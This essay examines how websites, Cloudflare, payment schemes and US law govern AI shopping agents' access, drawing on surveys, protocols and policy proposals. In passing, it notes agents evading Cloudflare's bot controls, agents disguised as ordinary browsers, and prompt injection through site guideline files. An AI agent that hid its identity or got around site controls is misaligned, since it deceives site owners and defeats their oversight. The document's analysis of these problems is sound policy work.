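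More detailed files can also contain more errors. The IETF mailing list message *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* describes how technicians add a rule to fix a temporary problem and nobody removes it. In its example, a robots.txt rule kept crawlers away from public domain material on the Library of Congress website. The rule did not reflect the Library's policy, yet even a deputy librarian could not get it removed. An agent that obeys such a rule is not following the site owner's wishes.

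Attackers could also use written guidelines for prompt injection. A shop could misuse them more mildly, for example by telling agents not to compare its prices with another shop's. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text and check it against the user's intentions. This is sensible, but it leaves the agent's developer to decide which of the shop's rules the agent should follow.

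### How many sites use these files

*From robots.txt to ai.txt*, by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, is the broadest survey and covered about four million domains. Robots.txt remained the dominant way to give crawlers permission, while files meant for AI were only beginning to spread, mainly among technology sites. Some llms.txt files linked to pages that the same sites' access rules blocked. The survey also covered ai.txt, a name that more than one proposal uses. Marro and colleagues describe a version from 2025, and Cardillo (2026) submitted another to the IETF.

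Estimates of llms.txt's popularity depend heavily on which sites are sampled. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, found the file on 28% of 137,000 domains that use its analytics. In the merchant census, 23.7% of 456 sites had one. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* reports that Originality.ai monitored more than three million sites and found the file on only about 1%, although the number had grown from 4,088 in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026. Originality.ai also found ai.txt on 397 sites.

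Publishing an llms.txt file seems to achieve little so far. Ahrefs found that 97% of the files in its sample received no requests in May 2026.

Hardly anyone has implemented the IETF's draft AI preferences. webhosting.today's *We audited the AI crawl posture of hosting companies* (2026) found that one of 736 hosting companies had done so. Marro et al. and Chowdhury describe working prototypes of their own systems, but no network of sites that uses them. Publishers who want to refuse AI training, meanwhile, have too many options. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which took over ACAP, now recommends thirteen techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

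Lawenda's survey suggests how a format could spread anyway. In October 2026, he checked 3.4 million reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for opt-outs from AI training. The share of sites with an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt rules for named crawlers or on Content Signals. No country had more than 173 sites with files in the TDM Reservation Protocol, a format designed for European opt-outs.

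Most of the Czech opt-outs came from one company's decision. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, apparently added a Content Signals line to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September 2026. Its template accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Across the platforms Lawenda studied, between 60% and 95% of a platform's sites had an opt-out when it was on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on.

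These rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took his site lists from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In his random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

The figures support Marro and colleagues' belief that defaults are powerful, though these defaults apply to sites rather than agents. They also raise the Do Not Track problem again, because an AI developer could argue that a line Shoptet wrote is not the shop owner's decision. Lawenda notes that the law has not settled whether such a line counts.

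### What the customer has authorised

Even if ShopHelper signed its order correctly and followed every rule in the shop's files, the shop would not know whether the customer wanted the shoe. Payment companies and AI developers are trying to document customers' intentions with mandates, which are signed records of what a customer has authorised an agent to buy. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe the main schemes.

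Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has two kinds of mandate. An Intent Mandate could record a customer's instruction to buy a trail shoe in size 42 for no more than $120. A Cart Mandate records the particular purchase. The shop must sign the checkout it offers, so it cannot easily deny the price later.

These records could help establish who is responsible when an order goes wrong. If the customer's instruction was for size 42 but the cart contained size 43, the agent probably made the mistake. If the cart was right but the wrong shoe arrived, the shop probably did. Who pays still depends on contracts, card rules and courts.

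Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly identifies the agent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, still an early draft, records what the shopper authorised the agent to do, but not whether the shop allows it. A shop that bans agents can still turn away one with a valid mandate from its customer. In the Amazon case, a mandate would have confirmed that the customer agreed to the purchase, but the companies were arguing about whether Amazon had to agree too.

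A mandate also does not prove that the signed cart matches what the person asked for. An agent could present the wrong cart because it misunderstood the request or because an attacker manipulated it. Requiring the customer's approval is a weaker safeguard against this if customers are in a hurry and rarely read what they approve.

Many shops do not publish enough for an agent to check a purchase against its instructions. In October 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues ran an automated check on 330 merchants, nearly all retailers. Their simpler program could work out the full price, including tax and shipping, at only 18 of them. Tax was the usual obstacle. The count may be too low, because an audit found that the tool often missed terms stated on the pages. Even an honest agent cannot be sure of staying within a $120 limit when the shop adds an unknown tax at the end.

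Refund terms can be just as unclear. On one airline's site, one page promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours, while another said that part of the fare was not refundable. An agent told to buy only a fully refundable ticket could not have determined from those pages whether a ticket qualified. The researchers closely examined this airline and three other merchants, and saw no offer that the merchant had signed before the point of purchase. If the customer later complained about the terms, the agent's record might be the only evidence of what the page had offered.

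Few shops have prepared for orders from agents. The Universal Commerce Protocol standardises checkout between agents and businesses, and a shop that supports it can publish a profile at a fixed address. In the merchant census, 28 of the 429 sites that the researchers could check had published one. Of those profiles, 21 pointed to shops on a single commerce platform, so much of this adoption, like the Czech opt-outs, may reflect one platform's decision more than the choices of individual shop owners.

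## 2025 to 2026: who decides which agents may enter

Signatures, permission files and mandates give a shop better information about an agent, but someone still has to decide whether to let the agent in. Few shop owners decide entirely on their own. Network companies set defaults for millions of sites, large platforms write terms that smaller ones may copy, and courts and regulators could overrule both.

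### Cloudflare's first defaults

Cloudflare receives a visitor's request before the site's own server does, and can forward or refuse it. It can therefore enforce rules that a site can only state in robots.txt, at least against visitors it recognises. In December 2024, Cloudflare began offering publishers an automatic block on crawlers that ignored robots.txt.

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and let existing customers block them with one click. Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025) describes this as a shift from opt-out to opt-in. That is true only for new customers who keep the default, but Lawenda's figures on platform defaults suggest that most would.

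Cloudflare also began writing robots.txt files for customers who had no time to manage their own. By September 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), more than 3.8 million domains used this service to refuse AI training.

Cloudflare's 2025 launch included Pay Per Crawl, which let AI companies pay sites for permission to crawl them. A year later Cloudflare began testing another arrangement, described in its *Pay Per Use* (2026). AI companies report when they have used a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. This may match payment to value more closely, since a crawler can fetch a page that no assistant ever uses. But Cloudflare has to rely on AI companies to report their use of a page, whereas it can count a crawler's requests itself.

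### Separate settings for search, agents and training

A single switch for "AI bots" didn't work well for some sites. In *Say it once*, Jin-Hee Lee of Cloudflare gives the example of a furniture shop that wants AI systems to crawl its pages and train on them, so that a chatbot recommends its sofas. A publisher that depends on advertising may want search engines to list its articles but not want anyone to train on them. In July 2026 Cloudflare therefore gave every customer separate settings for Search, Agent and Training.

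Cloudflare also started to classify bots by what they keep. Lee and Becker define three levels. An "immediate" bot interacts with the page but stores nothing, a "reference" bot may index the page, quote excerpts and link back, and a "full" bot may summarise and reproduce the page. An agent that buys a shoe could work at the "immediate" level. Cloudflare added the preference "use=reference" to the robots.txt files of all customers who used its managed service. Taken literally, this is a request that assistants not summarise those pages. Few of the owners had probably considered this before Cloudflare published the preference for them.

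### Which sites the September default covered

Cloudflare planned to block Training and Agent visitors by default on pages with advertisements, starting on 15 September 2026. Press accounts differed on whether the default would cover existing sites. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that it would also apply to free customers who had not changed their settings.

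Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* and *Bots Changelog* both limit the new defaults to new domains, which supports the narrower reading. For existing customers who had already blocked training, Cloudflare planned to extend that block to Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because each of these crawlers collects pages for both search and training.

It is unclear whether the default block on agents took effect. On 21 August, Lee described a revised default. New customers who tick "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain" refuse training by default, and everyone else starts with no blocks. Lee did not mention a default for agents. Cloudflare's documentation, updated six days later, still included the block on agents.

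Lee's account is probably the better guide because it is more specific and because Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, found that the documentation was still out of date on a related point after 15 September. If Lee is right, a new site has no general block on agents until its owner sets one. In September, an owner who wanted to know this would have had to compare a blog post with documentation that contradicted it.

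### The arrangement with Google, Apple and Microsoft

Under the July plan, sites that refused AI training would have lost their Google listings. On 15 September, Cloudflare introduced a compromise, which it presents in *Have it both ways* (2026) as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo describes the four settings that site owners now have for training.

| Setting for Training | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
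|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search; robots.txt asks their operators not to train on the pages |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages, including for search |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, including for search |

The second setting admits a mixed crawler only if Cloudflare has labelled it "Accountable". Lee had set out conditions for such crawlers in August. The operator must comply when a site's robots.txt refuses training, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show site owners which pages it made available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

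*Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already comply when sites disallow AI training. Microsoft is not due to support the robots.txt rule for Bing until early 2027, so in its case the label seems to be based partly on promised support.

Site owners gained a way to refuse training while staying in search results, and perhaps some evidence of whether operators comply. Google kept its single crawler, which, as Rijo points out, still receives pages whose owners refuse training. Google would also be the source of any evidence that it does not train on those pages.

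The compromise is easier on companies that don't meet one of Cloudflare's own standards. *Building a better internet with responsible AI bot principles* says each bot should have a single declared purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta run crawlers only for training, which Cloudflare can block. The three companies that combine several purposes in one bot get the pages and a chance to show that they keep their word. Cloudflare could hardly be as strict with them, because its customers need search traffic.

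Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, fewer than 1% refuse search, and Cloudflare now converts the existing training blocks into the new robots.txt rule. More than a fifth of web domains use Cloudflare, so its change affected the published rules of roughly 3.4% of all web domains. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that in November, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to honour a shared robots.txt opt-out from training. That opt-out concerns the use of content and does not cover whether a shopping agent may enter a site.

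### Rules that Cloudflare writes for its customers

A tool called Bot Preference Sync writes these rules by translating a customer's three settings into robots.txt lines, which it places above anything already in the file. For example, if the shoe shop refuses training, the tool adds a group that names the known training crawlers, followed by "Disallow: /". Cloudflare updates the list of names as it discovers new crawlers. The tool is on by default for new customers, and any customer can switch it off.

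Cloudflare's tool fixes a weakness of robots.txt. Site owners can take weeks or months to add a new crawler's name, but Cloudflare can add it for everyone at once. Lee also observes that some crawlers use a mismatch between a site's file and its actual blocks as a reason to ignore the file, and the tool keeps the two consistent.

Manic (2026) objects in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that the tool's three settings cannot express a separate policy for each crawler. Suppose the shoe shop has a sales agreement with one developer and wants to admit only that developer's agent. It can block the Agent category and write a custom exception in Cloudflare's firewall, but the tool does not read custom rules, so the shop's robots.txt would still refuse the agent that its firewall admits. The tool was meant to remove this kind of mismatch. Lee advises customers with such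 agreements to switch the tool off and write their own file.

### A registry of bots

In 1994 Koster could list every known robot on one page. BotBase, which Cloudflare launched in July 2026, is a modern version of that list, and Cloudflare can enforce it. The database records each known bot's operator and purposes, and anyone can look them up in a public directory.

The most valuable status Cloudflare gives a bot is "Verified". To get it, an operator has to show that it represents itself honestly and does not abuse its access. Cloudflare used to admit Verified bots by default. Since July 2026 the label has only made a bot eligible, and whether it gets in depends on the site's setting for that bot's category. Bots without the label remain blocked by default, according to Lee and Becker.

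Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) introduced a dashboard where operators can apply for an entry, correct it and follow its progress. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced that the company would keep checking whether Verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a server returns the code 429, which means "too many requests". Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status "a deterrent with teeth". An operator that broke a promise to obey robots.txt used to risk complaints and perhaps a block by one site at a time, but now it could lose access to a large part of the web at once.

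This penalty works only against bots that Cloudflare can recognise, and most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's free AI controls. An agent that runs in a customer's own browser and has never declared itself has no status to lose, so the registry is much less effective against dishonest operators that have not given their names.

Cloudflare defines the categories, decides which bots meet its conditions and sells the tools that apply those decisions. Its Developer Platform hosts automated programs, so some of the bots it judges belong to its own customers. Cloudflare publishes its classifications, so outsiders can spot mistakes, and site owners who disagree can change a setting or leave Cloudflare. Bot operators have neither option, because they don't choose which network company protects the sites they visit.

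Other large companies seem willing to accept this role. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and makers of browsers support PACT, a protocol for establishing trust in AI agents on Cloudflare's network. Their support could make the system more useful to shops, but it would also let some of the largest makers of agents and browsers help decide how smaller rivals earn trust.

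### What large sites write in their terms

Large sites can write their own rules and have the staff to enforce them. Their terms often contain several prohibitions that affect agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) cites Amazon, eBay, LinkedIn and the *New York Times* as examples of sites whose terms restrict automated access, the sharing of login details, or the use of content for machine learning and AI.

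These prohibitions apply to different agents. A ban on automated access covers every browser agent, even one that buys a single pair of shoes at human speed. A ban on sharing login details applies much more clearly to an agent that stores the customer's password on its developer's servers than to one that uses a browser where the customer has already signed in. A publisher's ban on AI uses of its articles clearly covers training and may cover summaries, but it has little to do with an agent that renews a reader's subscription.

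Amazon's terms are narrower in one respect, because they require agents to identify themselves, which implies that at least some agents may enter. In practice, Amazon still decides which ones, as its disputes over Comet and Muse show.

Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned of bans for anyone who experimented with the kind of automated access OpenClaw offers. A platform can ban users even if it cannot identify an agent's developer, since it only needs to know which account behaved like a program. For a user, losing an account with years of contacts could be worse than any damages a court would award for one breach of the terms.

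Some sites admit AI companies by agreement. Publishers have sold licences for training, and increasingly for the pages that assistants fetch to answer questions. Pattison and colleagues also mention marketplaces such as TollBit's, which license the work of many publishers together. These deals mostly give AI companies access to text. They are less useful to a customer who wants any competent agent to be able to order from any shop.

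Outsiders can read a site's terms but usually cannot see how the site applies them. Pattison and colleagues object that platforms often secretly block agents or degrade their access. When an agent fails at the checkout, its user may not be able to tell a deliberate refusal from a fault in the agent. The user then has no reason to complain to the shop, and a regulator has nothing to investigate.

### What American authorities could do

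The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet limits one anti-hacking statute and leaves sites free to block agents or ban them by contract. No American authority has yet set a general rule on when a site must admit a customer's agent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is the most obvious candidate. Pattison and colleagues doubt that it could create a right of access by regulation, because appeals courts struck down two of its major rules in 2025. They think it could instead act against companies one at a time, using its existing power over deceptive and unfair practices.

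A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. For example, a streaming service might sell a subscription as unrestricted access but slow down customers' agents without telling them. As more people rely on agents, the omission would affect more people's choice of service. But this theory gives the FTC little basis for challenging an open refusal, such as the one in Amazon's message to Muse's users.

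To prove that a ban on agents is unfair, the FTC would have to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. If a shop announces its ban, customers can avoid most of the harm by buying without an agent or going to another shop. The claim would be stronger against a dominant site with few substitutes, especially if it hid the block.

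Competition law is also difficult to use. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues look for a way around this rule in cases about product redesigns. In one, the medical company C.R. Bard changed its biopsy gun so that rivals' needles no longer fitted, and the change achieved nothing else. A shop that redesigned its checkout only to break other companies' agents could face a similar claim. Amazon would answer that it blocks agents for security reasons, and a court would have to decide whether those reasons were genuine.

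Congress could write a new rule, but it has barely started. Pattison and colleagues found mentions of agentic AI in a defence act in December 2025 and a House spending report in May 2026, and they knew of no state law on the subject. On 29 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which invites comments and has no legal force. The act's full name refers to "Gatekeeper Exchange" and "Nondiscriminatory Transfer". Pattison and colleagues consider the draft very close to their own proposal.

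### Three principles for agents' access

Pattison and colleagues argue that the public should debate these rules before platforms and developers settle them privately. They are philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, and one works at the AI company Imbue. Another, Noam Kolt, also worked on ScrapeBench. They write mainly from the consumer's point of view and propose three principles.

Under the principle of *delegation*, a person who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent. The agent needs no right of its own, because it exercises the user's. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, where turning the relative away overrides the patient. The agent must stay within what the user has authorised and the limits that apply to the user. If it also collected training data for its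 developer, it would exceed its authority and the principle would no longer protect it.

*Transparency* would require sites to disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why, and would require agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent could show that somebody had authorised it without revealing who.

The third principle is *proportional restriction*. A site could restrict agents only to prevent concrete risks, and it would need evidence about the class of agent it wanted to restrict. The evidence could come from past incidents or from safety tests that show a credible way for harm to occur. A restriction would have to advance its stated aim, be the mildest measure that achieves it, and have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks.

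Acceptable reasons for restricting agents include server load, fraud, other people's privacy, purchases of controlled substances and, in exceptional cases, the protection of places meant for humans, such as support groups. Protecting a site from competition and keeping customers' data locked in are not acceptable reasons.

Under these principles, Amazon could probably have required Perplexity's agent, Comet, to identify itself, but could not have excluded it. Transparency supports Amazon's first demand, which was for identification. Delegation favours Comet because the customer is allowed to shop at Amazon, so the case for excluding Comet altogether would depend on Amazon's evidence. The Ninth Circuit found that evidence weak, and a milder measure might have been enough, such as asking the customer to confirm each purchase.

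### The case for letting sites refuse

The strongest objection to delegation is that a subscription may not entitle the customer to use an agent. Sites can stop a subscriber from lending a password to a friend, and it is not obvious why they must treat an agent differently. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for a subscription, while an AI agent gets no private benefit and would never have been a customer.

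Even if an agent gains nothing from using a site, its developer benefits. Perplexity sells a product that is worth more because it works on other companies' sites. Subscription prices may also depend on people having limited time. A newspaper can afford to sell unlimited access because few subscribers read more than a handful of articles a day. An agent that reads every article each morning breaks no limit in the subscriber's contract, but the newspaper might never have offered that price to such a reader.

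Load raises a similar problem. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person for a single query. At that rate, if a shop has 100,000 visits a day and customers send agents for 5,000 of them, the shop's load almost doubles. The figure is anecdotal and comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Pattison and colleagues also note that training crawlers, which their principles do not protect, still cause most of the extra load. They would accept a limit on agents' requests, but the shop would have to show why it needed a ban.

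Pattison and colleagues are least convincing on advertising. Lee and Becker treated an advertisement as a sign that the site's owner wanted a human reader. Pattison and colleagues suspect that protecting advertising revenue is not a legitimate reason to block agents, and they point out that the law lets people use ad blockers. But a reader's freedom to block ads does not oblige a site to serve that reader, and many news sites refuse to do so until the reader turns the blocker off.

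Pattison and colleagues add that complaints about lost advertising are unconvincing from large platforms that have themselves taken publishers' content and readers. This is a fair reply to a search engine or a social network, but it doesn't address a small recipe site that has taken nothing. Pattison and colleagues expect licences and small automatic payments to replace some of the lost revenue, but the site would have to admit agents before it knew whether that was true.

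Large companies could also produce evidence more easily. Amazon can hire an expert to test Comet, but the shoe shop cannot test every new agent. The shop could cite AgentHeal or the break-in at Hugging Face, but neither shows what a particular shopping agent will do at its checkout. A sensible law might require only dominant platforms to justify their restrictions and leave everyone else free to refuse. Customers would keep most of the benefits of delegation, since one small shop's refusal matters little to them when others sell the same shoe.

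### The worry about private gatekeepers

Many small site owners would in practice use a default that somebody else chose, even under a rule that seems to protect them by letting every site refuse agents freely. If a million shops turn away an agent because of one company's setting, the effect on the customer is much closer to a dominant platform's ban than to a million separate decisions.

Proportional restriction could help if it applied to the network company as well as the site. The company would need evidence that a whole category causes harm before blocking it by default, but an owner who deliberately chose the same block would not. Pattison and colleagues include cloud security providers among those with almost unlimited discretion to block agents, but they address their principles mainly to platforms.

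Transparency could make the gatekeepers stronger. If every agent has to prove who it is and whom it acts for, shops will need somebody to check the proof and track abuses. Cloudflare already does much of this. Lee and Becker admit that their system may not work for people who cannot "afford to be identifiable", and they suggest that companies explore ways to limit visitors' requests without identifying them. Pattison and colleagues propose letting an agent prove it is authorised without naming its user. This would protect the user's privacy, but the shop would still have to trust whoever issued the proof.

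The two halves of the transparency principle also depend on each other. Developers have little incentive to declare their agents until sites need a reason to refuse them, and sites have little incentive to accept that limit while agents are disguised as Chrome. A law could impose both duties at the same time. Under Cloudflare's arrangement, Google, Apple and Microsoft promised more disclosure and kept their access, which achieved a limited version of this exchange without a law. But those companies could offer sites search traffic, and the developer of a new shopping agent has nothing comparable to bargain with.
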